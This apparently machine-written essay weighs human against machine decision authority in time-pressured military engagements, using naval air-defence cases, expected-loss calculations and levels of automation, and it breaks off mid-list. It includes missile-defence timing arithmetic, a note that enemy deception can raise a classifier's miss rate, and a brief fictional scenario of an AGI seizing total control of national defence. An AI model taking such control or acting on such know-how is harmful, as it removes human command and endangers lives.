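# Human and AI authority in military decisions under time pressure

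## The question and the terms it needs

Decision authority in a military is the right to make a binding decision on a given matter, even if another person or a machine prepared it. People in a chain of command have traditionally held this authority. Machines now do more and more of the preparation, and some air defence systems can also select a target and fire without waiting for a person. The division of authority matters most when a threat leaves seconds or minutes to respond, because there is no time to discuss who decides. A military has to settle in advance who or what makes each decision, and what happens if the person responsible does not decide in time.

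The British destroyer HMS Gloucester met such a threat off Kuwait early on 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War. According to the official despatch on the campaign in The Gazette, her radar picked up a fast-moving contact leaving the coast 21 miles to the west. In less than a minute, the team in the operations room, from which a crew fights its ship, judged the contact to be a Silkworm anti-ship missile and fired two Sea Dart missiles, which destroyed it. A mistake in either direction could have killed people. Allied ships, including a US battleship, lay in the missile's path, but the blip on the screen looked identical to those of American aircraft returning to their carrier, as Connors recounts in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*.

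An engagement of this sort runs through five steps:

1. A sensor detects an object. Gloucester's radar showed a contact as it left the coastline.
2. The crew identifies the object as aircraft or missile, friendly or hostile. Michael Riley, the officer watching the radar, took it for a missile.
3. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to fire, wait or hold fire.
4. The ship fires. The captain of the American destroyer USS Carney told reporters, according to Task & Purpose, that his crew first had to make sure that nobody was out on deck.
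5. The crew assesses the result, to learn whether the missile hit and whether to fire again.

The hard part on Gloucester was identifying the contact. Riley said afterwards that it had moved faster than an aircraft, but the experts who replayed the radar tapes found that he could not have measured its speed in the time he had. Further analysis showed that the missile, which flew lower than the jets, emerged from the radar clutter over the land later and farther out to sea, and this made it seem faster. Riley had watched a great many returning jets and noticed the difference without being able to name it. He was right, but one correct call is not enough to estimate an error rate. Nobody could have written his reason into an order or a program beforehand, because he did not know it himself.

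The decision can also be to do nothing. In early 2024, the BBC watched the crew of HMS Diamond in the Red Sea respond to a shout of "fireball", the code for a detected missile launch (*On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks*). The crew sounded the alarm, tracked the missile's path, and lowered the threat level from red to yellow to white when they saw it was not heading for them.

### Two senses of "superior"

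The "superior decision-maker", whether a person or a machine, can mean the one that is right more often given the same information and time. It can also mean the one with higher rank, whose decision stands when the two disagree. Measurement can in principle establish which is right more often, but rank comes from a law, an order or a commander's delegation, not from test scores.

The two diverged on the night of 21 December 2024. The American cruiser USS Gettysburg, which ran air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came back to land. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Gettysburg's team had mistaken a returning jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, the reverse of the error that Riley avoided.

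*Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that other people had better information at that moment. The aircrews knew they were friendly, and a call came over a voice circuit: "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on what others had identified as an enemy missile. None of them had authority over the cruiser's weapons. The cruiser's captain did, but the investigators concluded that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The battle watch captain, who could have called off the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

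This does not mean the Navy should give the strike group's lawyer authority over a cruiser's missiles, because on another night the same lawyer might see less than the captain. Whoever assigns authority has to do so before the track appears, without knowing who will have the best picture, and has to weigh things other than accuracy, such as who will answer for the outcome. In this case the captain answered for it, and the Navy replaced him a little over a month after the shootdown. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators called his decision wrong given all the information available to him.

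A machine would not obviously have had a better claim to decide that night. Gettysburg carried Aegis, an automated system for command and weapons control, and the ship's equipment for telling friend from foe had failed repeatedly during the cruise. The sailors on watch did not know that it was not working. Breaking Defense reported that the investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Software that used the same equipment to identify aircraft would probably have started from the same false picture. It might still have performed better than the crew, for example by flagging that the friend-or-foe replies were out of date. Even if it had, the Navy would have had to decide whether such a warning could block the captain's order to fire.

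### Command, authority and the loop

Command is the lawful authority to set aims for forces and direct them, with responsibility for the result. SCSP's *Digits Collide* (2024), a paper from an American think tank on technology and security, defines it more narrowly as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates to assign missions. Control is the monitoring and adjusting of forces so that they carry out command decisions. Machines already do much of the work of control, such as tracking aircraft or steering a missile in flight, and few people object. The dispute is over how much command authority can pass to machines.

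Engagement authority is decision authority over whether to fire at a particular target. A person can supply the judgement behind that decision without holding the authority to make it. Riley's reading of the radar informed the decision, but the decision belonged to whoever had the right to release the Sea Darts. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions but has no authority to order them, so formally it has the same role as Riley's reading of the radar. Pre-delegation is a commander's granting of authority in advance, within stated limits, to a subordinate or a machine. Delegation is ordinary in the military. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* lists a framework for delegating authority as one of the major elements of command and control, along with the commander, the process and the technical systems.

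Three phrases describe a person's role in a machine's action. Suppose Gloucester's computer had been able to launch her missiles. With a human in the loop, the computer proposes each shot and fires only if an officer approves it. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a supervising officer stops it. With a human out of the loop, it selects the target and fires before anyone can intervene, and the crew's part ended when they switched it on and set its limits. If an officer is still deciding when time runs out, the computer therefore does not fire if he is in the loop, but does if he is on the loop.

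These positions describe single decisions better than they describe whole weapons. A crew might approve each shot at an aircraft but let the same system fire by itself at a sea-skimming missile. The position also depends on how much time the person has. A supervisor with a stop button and two seconds to use it is on the loop according to the manual, but out of it in practice if no one can react that fast. An analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes this as a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a fielded system exercises before anyone can intervene; the US policy of requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not by itself close that gap. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, maps rising levels of autonomy against the human role at each. At the lowest level, software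 gathers data and makes recommendations while the person remains the direct decision-maker. The paper warns that judgement gets compressed and authority diffuses as autonomy rises. It recommends that organisations insist that human judgement defines command authority under all conditions, which settles who is in command but not whether the human's judgement will be better.

### Seconds, hours and days

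The time budget is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work. Missile defence has the smallest time budget. Diamond's officers said they had two minutes from the launch of a ballistic missile flying at more than three times the speed of sound. Carney's captain said the whole sequence, from working out whether a missile was inbound to clearing the deck, took nine to 20 seconds. In that time a person can confirm or refuse, and perhaps notice something odd, but can hardly ask for a second opinion.

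Striking a moving target, or replanning an air operation already under way, takes minutes to hours. On the evening before the Gettysburg shootdown, for example, the Houthis answered American air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders switched strike jets to defence against drones and missiles. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called up his chain of command to voice concern, according to Marine Corps Times. There was time for him to object and for a superior to listen, but there was no such time later that night, when missiles were in the air.

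Campaign planning takes days. American doctrine has commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead (Hoehn, 2022, *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*). Land, air and maritime commanders each write their own plan based on the intent of the commander above them. They use large staffs and few computer tools, and often coordinate by telephone.

Defence officials want to shorten the time military decisions take. According to Hoehn, they have argued that future wars may require leaders to decide within hours, minutes or potentially seconds, and that the pace of cyber operations and the contest over radio frequencies could exceed what people can manage. That argument underlies CJADC2, the US effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. Some veterans doubt that speed is the main thing lacking. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, told Military Times that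 a leader's understanding of a situation can diverge from reality within minutes, and John Spencer, a retired Army officer, called "the all-seeing eye" a myth. Both men speak from experience and not from measurement, but the Gettysburg investigation describes the kind of divergence Macaskill meant.

Who should decide may well differ between these timescales. When seconds remain, waiting for a person's approval can mean losing the ship, which is the strongest reason for giving a machine engagement authority. A staff with three days can check a machine's draft plan line by line, so speed is a reason to use the machine but very little reason to let it give the orders. Decisions on different timescales also affect one another. What went wrong in seconds aboard Gettysburg began partly in the planning, when the air wing's air-defence brief went out without full approval and did not reach every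 unit involved. A machine that fires in seconds likewise works within limits that people chose hours or months earlier.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

"Machine" here covers at least three kinds of software, which fail in different ways. Rule-based automation, which older automatic air defences largely use, acts on conditions that people wrote down. A rule might treat a track as hostile if it flies above a set speed, below a set height and sends no friendly reply. An engineer can read the rule and predict what the system will do with a given input, but the rule fails when the input is false or its writers did not foresee the case.

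A machine-learning classifier derives its criteria from labelled examples and returns a category, often with a score for how well the object fits. It might have picked up Riley's cue without anyone naming it, if its training data included enough low-flying missiles emerging from behind coastal clutter. That condition is hard to meet for a weapon that crews seldom encounter. The score is also unreliable when the object resembles nothing in the training data, because a classifier can give a high score to the wrong category.

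A language-model planner uses a description of the forces and the aim to generate text that outlines courses of action, which are proposed plans that specify which forces do what, where and when. A draft may read well but require an aircraft to fly farther than its fuel allows, and the same request can produce different plans on different runs.

Evidence about one kind of system may not apply to another. A trial in which a language model drafts plans faster than a staff is no evidence of how well a classifier separates jets from missiles, and an accident with a rule-based air defence system is little evidence about either. Writers on the subject often blur the difference. Hoehn says he uses "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" more or less interchangeably, which is reasonable in a survey for legislators but makes it hard to tell which kind of system a given hope or worry concerns.

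### The question before Congress

In a January 2022 report for the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of the US Congress, Hoehn described two of the doubts that analysts had raised about joint all-domain command and control. The first was about who would hold decision authority across domains, since the military has traditionally delegated it within each domain to a land, air or maritime commander. The second was about how much the system would need a human to make decisions in real time, and whether it would be appropriate to reduce human involvement.

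The two are linked because a machine that needs human approval has to wait for a particular human. If software proposes that a ship strike a target that an aircraft found for a ground unit, three commanders may each have some claim to approve the strike, or each may assume that another does. Settling who decides may take longer than the engagement allows, which makes it tempting to accept the software's proposal.

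Hoehn also says that Congress has usually treated "who commands forces?" as a matter of legal authority and "how do you command forces?" as a matter of technology. He expects that division to weaken as algorithms make recommendations to commanders who may not understand the information or the process behind them. Such a commander still has the right to refuse a recommendation but, with seconds left and no independent way to check it, has little basis for doing so. The software's design then determines much of what the chain of command was supposed to decide.

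## How time and error rates decide who should hold authority

When an anti-ship missile skims the sea, the curve of the Earth puts an upper limit on the time budget. A ship's radar cannot see past the horizon, so nobody on board can start deciding until the missile comes up over it. The distance follows from Pythagoras: an antenna at height h above a sphere of radius R has a line of sight of roughly √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly towards the surface, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the Earth's true radius. The missile also flies at some height, so its own horizon distance adds to the ship's. With heights in metres and the answer in kilometres:

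radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

For a radar antenna 20 metres high and a missile flying at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 27.6 km. RF Essentials, a radio engineering site, calculates 31.8 km for a 30-metre antenna, so ten more metres of height add only about 4 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 27.6 km in 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 31 seconds.

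Much of that time is not available for deciding. The radar needs several looks to establish a track, the launcher has to respond, and the interceptor has to fly out. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, calculate that a system with a reaction time of 10 seconds lets a missile at the speed of sound come 3.43 km closer before anything leaves the ship. Suppose that tracking and launch together take 10 seconds, that the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, and that it must hit the missile at least 5 km away:

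| Time remaining | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| From the horizon to a point 5 km away | 75 s | 25 s |
| After subtracting the interceptor's flight | 70 s | 20 s |
| After subtracting tracking and launch | 60 s | 10 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time for a decision to a sixth, because tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. It also leaves no time to fire again if the first shot misses. If the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether the first shot hit before firing another, they still have about 46 seconds for the first decision against the slow missile. Against the fast one, they would have to launch the first interceptor before the missile came over the horizon.

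These figures are favourable, since a radar may not detect a missile as soon as it clears the horizon. Ousborne, in an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warned that clutter near land together with sea-skimming missiles could overburden many existing naval sensors, and called for more automation. The Silkworm that Gloucester faced came out of such clutter. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 km for the same missile. At 900 metres per second, that gives more than four minutes of warning if the radar is powerful enough and the ship receives its data. Ballistic missiles such as those Diamond faced fly high, so the horizon matters less, and the two minutes her officers had depended mostly on the missiles' speed and distance.

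### Comparing expected losses

When a decision must be made within 10 seconds, a person may answer too late, but a machine may answer in time and be wrong, so the time limit alone can't settle which should decide. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes comparing the two by expected value and giving the task to whichever does better. The calculation uses the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the benefit of right decisions and the harm of wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure. It does not account for speed, so for missile defence it must also include the chance that the person decides in time.

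The quantities are:

- p, the chance that the track is hostile
- m, the rate of missed threats, meaning hostile tracks at which the ship does not fire
- f, the rate of wrongful firings at friendly or neutral tracks
- Cm and Cf, the costs of a missed threat and a wrongful firing
- q, the chance that the person decides before the time budget runs out

The machine always answers in time, so its expected loss is

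p·m·Cm + (1 − p)·f·Cf

The loss under human authority depends on whether the person decides in time. With probability q they do, and the same formula applies with the person's own error rates. With probability 1 − q they don't, and the loss depends on the default, which is what happens when no decision comes. If the default is to hold fire, every hostile track gets through and the loss is p·Cm. If the default is to fire, every friendly track is fired on and the loss is (1 − p)·Cf.

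An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Missing a threat and firing at a friendly track each count as a loss of 1. The machine misses 5% of threats and fires at 20% of friendly tracks, while the person makes each error 5% of the time. The default is to hold fire.

For a track that is 90% likely to be hostile, the machine's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065. A person's loss is only 0.05 if they decide in time, but the loss from a time-out is 0.9. The person therefore has the lower expected loss only if q, the probability of deciding in time, exceeds about 0.98, so two time-outs in a hundred cancel the advantage of better judgement.

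If a track is 10% likely to be hostile, the machine's loss rises to 0.185. The person's loss ranges from 0.05, when the answer always comes in time, to 0.10, when it never does, so the person is better at any q.

The reversal comes from a change in the mix of hostile and friendly tracks. If 900 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, the machine fires at 855 hostile tracks and 20 friendly ones. If only 100 are hostile, it fires at 95 hostile tracks and 180 friendly ones, so about two-thirds of its shots are mistakes. The machine's error rates are the same in both cases, but its weakness is firing at friendly tracks, and the second case has nine times as many of them.

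The default matters as much. At p = 0.1 even a crew that never answers beats the machine, which is no tribute to the crew's judgement. Holding fire is simply a good policy when few tracks are hostile, and with these error rates it beats the machine whenever p is below about 0.17. A different default changes the result, as this table of the q a person needs shows:

| Chance the track is hostile | Machine's loss | Default: hold fire | Default: fire | Default: do what the machine recommends |
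|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | above 0.98 | above 0.70 | any above 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.185 | any | above 0.84 | any above 0 |

In the last column, giving the person authority always produces the better result, because a timely human decision is better than the machine's and a late one is no worse than leaving the machine in charge. A navy with such a crew and machine could give the person authority for as long as the person can use it, then transfer it to the machine.

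The weight given to each kind of error can also change who should decide. A destroyer carries far more people than a fighter, so suppose a missed threat has a weight of Cm = 10 and a wrongful firing still has a weight of Cf = 1. At p = 0.1, the loss is now 0.23 for the machine, 0.095 for a person who decides in time, and 1 for holding fire. The person now needs a q above 0.85 to do better than the machine, whereas before any q was enough. Only the products p·Cm and (1 − p)·Cf enter the comparison, so giving a miss ten times the weight has the same effect as making the odds of a hostile track ten times as high. Two officers who agree on the facts of the radar picture can still disagree about who should decide if they weigh a ship against an aircraft differently.

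It is also fair to object that the machine's designers can change its error rates by moving its threshold. If a stricter threshold turned its 5% misses and 20% wrongful firings into 20% misses and 5% wrongful firings, its loss at p = 0.1 (with the two errors again weighted equally) would fall from 0.185 to 0.065. The person would then need a q above 0.70. A test that uses the same threshold at every value of p may therefore show only that somebody chose the wrong threshold.

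The time available affects the comparison through q. Suppose a crew decides within 10 seconds half the time and within 60 seconds 99% of the time. If p is 0.9 and the default is to hold fire, the crew should have authority over the slow missile in the earlier table, because the crew's loss is about 0.059 and the machine's is 0.065. The machine should have authority over the fast missile, because the crew's loss there is 0.475. Haste may also make the crew's timely decisions worse. Neerincx and colleagues draw on models in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decide. A deadline can lower that threshold, making the decision faster and potentially less accurate. If haste raised both of the crew's error rates from 5% to 10%, its loss at p = 0.9 would be at least 0.10, and the machine would be better even if the crew always decided in time.

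### Levels of automation

So far the choice has been between a person and a machine, but there are many arrangements in between. Engineers usually describe them with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a later version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the possible actions.
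3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own logic calls for it.
10. It acts alone and ignores the person.

At level 5 the human is in the loop, at level 6 on the loop, and from level 7 upwards out of the loop. Inagaki draws the line of authority between levels 5 and 6, with the human having the final say up to level 5 and the system able to act without a human decision from level 6.

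*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four types of function because designers can automate each to a different degree, so a single number cannot describe a whole weapon system. On Gloucester, the radar detected a contact (information acquisition), Riley interpreted it (information analysis), the choice to fire was decision selection, and the launch was action implementation. Designers of a modern ship might automate information acquisition and action implementation almost completely but leave decision selection at level 4 or 5.

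Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council recommended something similar for air traffic control. The committee thought that information gathering and analysis could and should be highly automated, but that human controllers should make the decisions, with an exception for some decision aids then under development.

This compromise is less safe than it looks, because automated information can also take away part of a decision. Inagaki describes an airliner whose engine catches fire late in the takeoff run. The sensors may detect the fire at once, but the aircraft's computer holds back the fire bell until, for example, the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed. The delay is sensible because an alarm could distract the pilot from flying, but it also means the pilot can't make any decision about the fire until the cockpit shows it. Likewise, if a warship's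 software filters tracks before they reach the captain's screen, firing may be automated at level 5 while identifying what there is to fire at is automated at a far higher level.

Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. Researchers dispute how well the levels predict that change. Replying to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems designers of real systems face. The scale is useful for specifying whether the human or the machine can act without the other, but much less useful for predicting how well a tired watch team will perform at level 5.

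### Inagaki's case for trading authority

Engineers long followed the principle of "human-centred automation", under which the person must always have final authority over the machine. Inagaki thinks the principle is reasonable in general but doubts that it suits every occasion. He cites Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids, who argued that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. A pilot with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one.

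His main example is the rejected takeoff. An engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. If the airliner is below a speed called V1, the pilot should brake; otherwise, the pilot should take off and return for an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, choose, and begin to close the throttles.

In Inagaki's model the engine sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms, or can hesitate to call the alert either true or false. Wrong and late decisions carry costs that vary with the situation. Inagaki then calculated the expected loss after an alert and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should hold authority throughout:

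- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate.
- Between the two, the answer depends on the situation.

V1, the takeoff decision speed, corresponds to the last useful moment in a missile engagement. Hesitation has a default outcome here too, since an aircraft keeps accelerating if its pilot does nothing. The general rule resembles the result of the loss formula. Automation should have authority when the person cannot respond effectively in the time available, and the person should have it otherwise. A machine should not get authority merely because it is faster, since a person who needs 8 seconds to respond and has 10 can still act in time.

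Inagaki's analysis also showed that leaving the pilot in authority at all times would require a different display. Cockpits show "Engine failure", which pilots must interpret as "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and they sometimes get this wrong. A display that says "Go" or "Abort" removes that step. In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as dynamic trading of authority did. Such a display also gives the pilot less chance to notice when the computer has misinterpreted something, a drawback the experiment did not need to account for.

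Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied similar reasoning to driving. When a car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing, the computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer detects the danger, detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two steps. If those steps succeed with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, and the driver responds in time with a probability of 0.80, a warning prevents about 75% of such accidents and automatic braking about 94%. The paper multiplies the probabilities in this way, but the values used here are illustrative. On this measure, automatic braking can never do worse than a warning, because a warning also depends on the driver's response.

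The measure leaves out the cars that were in no danger. The computer can misclassify a safe situation as unsafe, and it does so equally often whether it then warns the driver or brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that wrongful braking is more serious than a false warning, since another car may hit the stopped car from behind. They add that waiting longer before judging would reduce such mistakes, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. For a ship, the equivalent mistake is firing a missile at a friendly aircraft. Automatic action is therefore better for weapons only where wrongful firings are rare enough, or do little enough harm, that it has the lower loss under the whole formula. In the example with p = 0.1, wrongful firings made up nearly all of the machine's loss.

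In simulator studies that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept a system that blocked them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so distrust of its accuracy can hardly have been the whole reason. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people tolerate a machine that does what they failed to do and resist one that stops them from doing what they want. If the same is true aboard ship, officers may find it easier to accept a machine that fires when they are silent than one that blocks a shot they have ordered, which is the kind that would have been useful on Gettysburg.

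A "soft" version stiffened the steering wheel but still let drivers change lanes by using more force. A weapon might do the same by requiring a second, deliberate confirmation when its identification data conflict with an order to fire. That would take a second or two, which the crew would have against the slow missile but might not against the fast one.

Trading authority between human and machine has its own dangers. In 1994 an Airbus crashed at Nagoya after the pilot unintentionally set the autopilot to climb away from the runway, then tried to land without properly cancelling that mode. The pilot and autopilot gave the aircraft opposite commands. Very frequent handovers also disrupted performance in an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, which switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. A missile engagement that lasts 31 seconds leaves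 time for one handover at most, and the crew has to know beforehand what will trigger it.

Laboratory results are mixed on whether people or the system should switch the automation on. Inagaki reports one study in which people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to switch it on. In another, automatic switching worked better when the workload could jump without warning. In a third, tired participants tended not to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. Fatigue and sudden jumps in workload are both common on a warship under attack, which favours automatic switching. However, a laboratory tracking task is quite different from a decision to kill.

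### Approval and veto

Level 5 is approval and level 6 is veto. They differ only if the officer does not respond, in which case the ship holds fire under approval and fires under veto. The same difference separates a person in the loop from a person on the loop.

In the loss formula, approval and veto differ in the share of cases, 1 − q, in which the officer does not answer. Approval then holds fire, with an expected loss of p·Cm, while veto lets the machine decide alone. Veto is therefore better when the machine alone would have a lower expected loss than never firing. With the first set of error rates and equal costs, this is true only when p is above 0.17. The officer's speed changes how much the choice matters, but not which option is better. The choice hardly matters when the officer nearly always answers. It matters more as time shrinks, because approval gets closer to never firing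 and veto gets closer to leaving every decision to the machine.

The test assumes that q is the same under both arrangements, which may not be true. An officer who must press a button before anything happens has a reason to look at the screen, while one whose silence counts as consent may look less often. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or its silence without enough checking, could make this worse. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight experiment in which pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left weapon release to them than under full automation. That supports leaving weapon release to the pilot, at least when there is time. Inagaki describes a simulation of a nuclear plant emergency with more mixed results. Of levels 5, 6 and 7, veto gave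 the shortest expected time to complete the procedure, but level 7, which allows no veto, put the least mental load on the operator.

An officer's silence is also hard to interpret afterwards. If the system acts unless vetoed, an officer who studied the track and agreed leaves the same record as one who was looking at another screen. If the system needs approval to act, a deliberate refusal can look the same as indecision unless there is a separate button for "no".

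A veto works well where a mistaken action does little harm. Inagaki's example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system in combat aircraft, which issues a pull-up warning and takes control only if the pilot does not respond vigorously. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, while failing to make a necessary one can mean flying into a mountain. With a missile launcher, firing by mistake and failing to fire when needed can both kill people.

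A ship can use different arrangements for different threats. Inagaki lists three modes for Aegis, the system that Gettysburg carried: manual, a mode in which the machine prepares the engagement but an operator presses the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for threats that leave the operator too little time. A small set of rules determines which mode applies. Whoever writes the rules decides in advance whether the system will fire at each kind of track if the operator doesn't respond. A commander might require approval for anything that could be an aircraft and allow automatic fire at an object that is low, fast and closing on the ship. Making these decisions in advance is called pre-delegation, and it leaves time to argue about p and the two costs.

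### What the formula leaves out

*Correlated errors.* A human check on a machine's proposal offers less protection when the human and the machine misjudge the same tracks. Suppose the machine wrongly proposes to fire at 20% of friendly tracks and the officer misjudges 5% of friendly tracks. If their errors are independent, the ship fires at only 1% of friendly tracks. But the officer and the machine often rely on the same radar and identification equipment, as they did on Gettysburg. If all the officer's errors fall on tracks that the machine has also misjudged, the ship fires at 5% of friendly tracks. In that case, adding a second sensor may prevent more errors than adding a second person's judgment. Inagaki and Sheridan make a related assumption of independence in their driving model, between the computer's errors in reading the traffic and its errors in reading the driver.

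*Deception.* The formula treats p, m and f as fixed, but an enemy can change them. An attacker who makes missiles look like returning jets might raise the machine's miss rate from 5% to 50%. At p = 0.9, with the other numbers unchanged, the machine's loss would then be 0.47, and a person would need a q of only about 0.51 to do better. The same trick may fool the person too. An enemy can also exploit the default on time-out if they know it. If the ship holds fire when its crew doesn't respond in time, the enemy can benefit from overloading the crew with tracks. If the ship fires by default, the enemy can try to provoke a shot at an airliner.

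*Unknown error rates.* The worked example required a q above 0.98. To show this with 95% confidence, a crew would have to decide in time in 149 trials without failing once, and the trials would have to resemble combat. Few crews face that many real missiles. Estimates of m and f come largely from tests, where the range staff know what each object is and the enemy has not had a chance to adapt. The base rate is also hard to estimate because it can change within an evening when a carrier starts recovering its aircraft. If a small change in any of these numbers reverses the answer, the calculation has not settled who should decide.

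The formula gives a wrongful firing the same weight whether an officer ordered it or a machine launched on its own, but the two may differ under the law and in the eyes of the crew and the families of the dead. The formula also does not specify who sets Cm and Cf, although setting them amounts to deciding how many friendly aircraft a navy will risk to save a ship. Giving a person the final word does not by itself settle who is responsible for the result. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt it is wise to blame an operator for an accident merely because the operator held all the authority, if there was too little time to use it.

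## Positions on what commanders can hand to machines

The loss formula compares a person with a machine for one shot at one track. A commander must also choose which kinds of decisions machines may make across a whole force. Writers disagree about this partly because they have different wars in mind, from a drone-swarm battle lasting minutes to a campaign whose aims change from week to week.

### The argument from an opponent's speed

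A military may have little choice about delegating decisions to machines if its enemy does so first. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026), a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. Lacey argues that software will observe, decide and act in microseconds, so a force that stops to ask a person will act on outdated information. Some writers call fighting at this pace "hyperwar".

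Lacey imagines thousands of swarms fighting at once. If a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 of them attacking the first of its ten targets, a software agent reassigns the remaining drones. Agents with wider authority can bring in drones from elsewhere or abandon an operation in the Taiwan Strait that is going badly. Beforehand, people write a statement of the commander's intent, and the commander gives the system no further orders after it. Lacey expects the statement to run to tens of thousands of pages, and it has to contain every moral limit because the software will supply none of its own.

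This scenario assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lacey describes as software that does every cognitive task at least as well as people. He says his predictions require AGI, but also that its absence would make little difference because the US military has enough recorded exercises and simulations to train a specialised equivalent. He cites no test in which such a system beat a force that waited for human approval. His examples from Iran and Gaza show faster targeting, but whether faster targeting wins depends on which other parts of an operation take time.

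Suppose two forces trade shots, and each useful shot has the same small chance of deciding the fight. One force uses software that decides in 1 second. The other needs 11 seconds because a person must approve. Each side's chance of landing the decisive shot first is its rate of useful shots divided by the combined rate of both sides. With these invented numbers, the results are:

| Situation | Time per shot | Chance that the faster side wins |
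|---|---|---|
| Deciding is the only step | 1 s against 11 s | 92% |
| Finding, aiming and firing add 60 s | 61 s against 71 s | 54% |
| As above, but approval raises the share of useful shots from 60% to 80% | 61 s against 71 s | 47% |

Deciding faster gives almost no advantage when physical steps take most of the time, and a slower but more accurate decision-maker can do better. Lacey's argument is therefore strongest for jamming and attacks on computer networks, where little besides the decision takes time. It is also strong for last-second missile defence, which this model doesn't cover, because a ten-second delay can make a ship miss its only chance to fire.

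Lacey concedes that drones and missiles may run out before either side wins decisively, that the loser may refuse to accept defeat, and that AI may break down in situations outside its training data, so he still wants a well-trained conventional force. His claim is therefore only about who wins the opening exchange, which may not decide the war.

Speed also gives neither side an edge if both have it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, contains a fictional scenario in which an American AGI takes total control of national defence in May 2030. Within 12 hours, its Chinese counterpart judges a threat nearly certain and attacks. The two systems destroy each other, and within hours virtually no advanced technology works. Fiction is not evidence that this would happen, but the scenario describes an outcome that people overlook when they assume the faster side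 wins.

False alarms are the hardest problem for Lacey. He wants a human to make the decision to start a war, because false alerts have brought the world close to nuclear war before. He also wants military systems to defend themselves without authorization once an enemy attacks, and in his scenario the first seconds include massive attacks on enemy systems. But software then has to determine whether the enemy has attacked, and if it is wrong, it starts the war that only a human was supposed to start. Lacey answers that the first decisive battles may be lost before a president can decide. That is a good reason to let software shoot down incoming missiles or close a compromised network, but a much weaker reason to let it strike back across the whole front.

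### Human command and machine control

Officers have long delegated decisions without giving up command. Under mission command, a commander states the intent, meaning the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. For example, a lieutenant might be ordered to hold a bridge until noon so that the brigade can cross. If the brigade crosses elsewhere at ten, a good lieutenant sees that the bridge may no longer matter, even though the order to hold it until noon still stands. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes US Army doctrine as requiring competent leaders and staffs who trust each other and share an understanding of the situation.

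Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, see a weakness in mission command as the US military practises it. An enemy can jam communications and leave a junior commander alone with a force but no planning staff. That commander may decide badly or fall back on standard tactics, which the enemy can predict. Their remedy is "decision-centric warfare", in which humans command and machines control:

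1. The commander enters tasks into a computer, with their priority, timing, location and acceptable risk, and estimates the enemy's strength.
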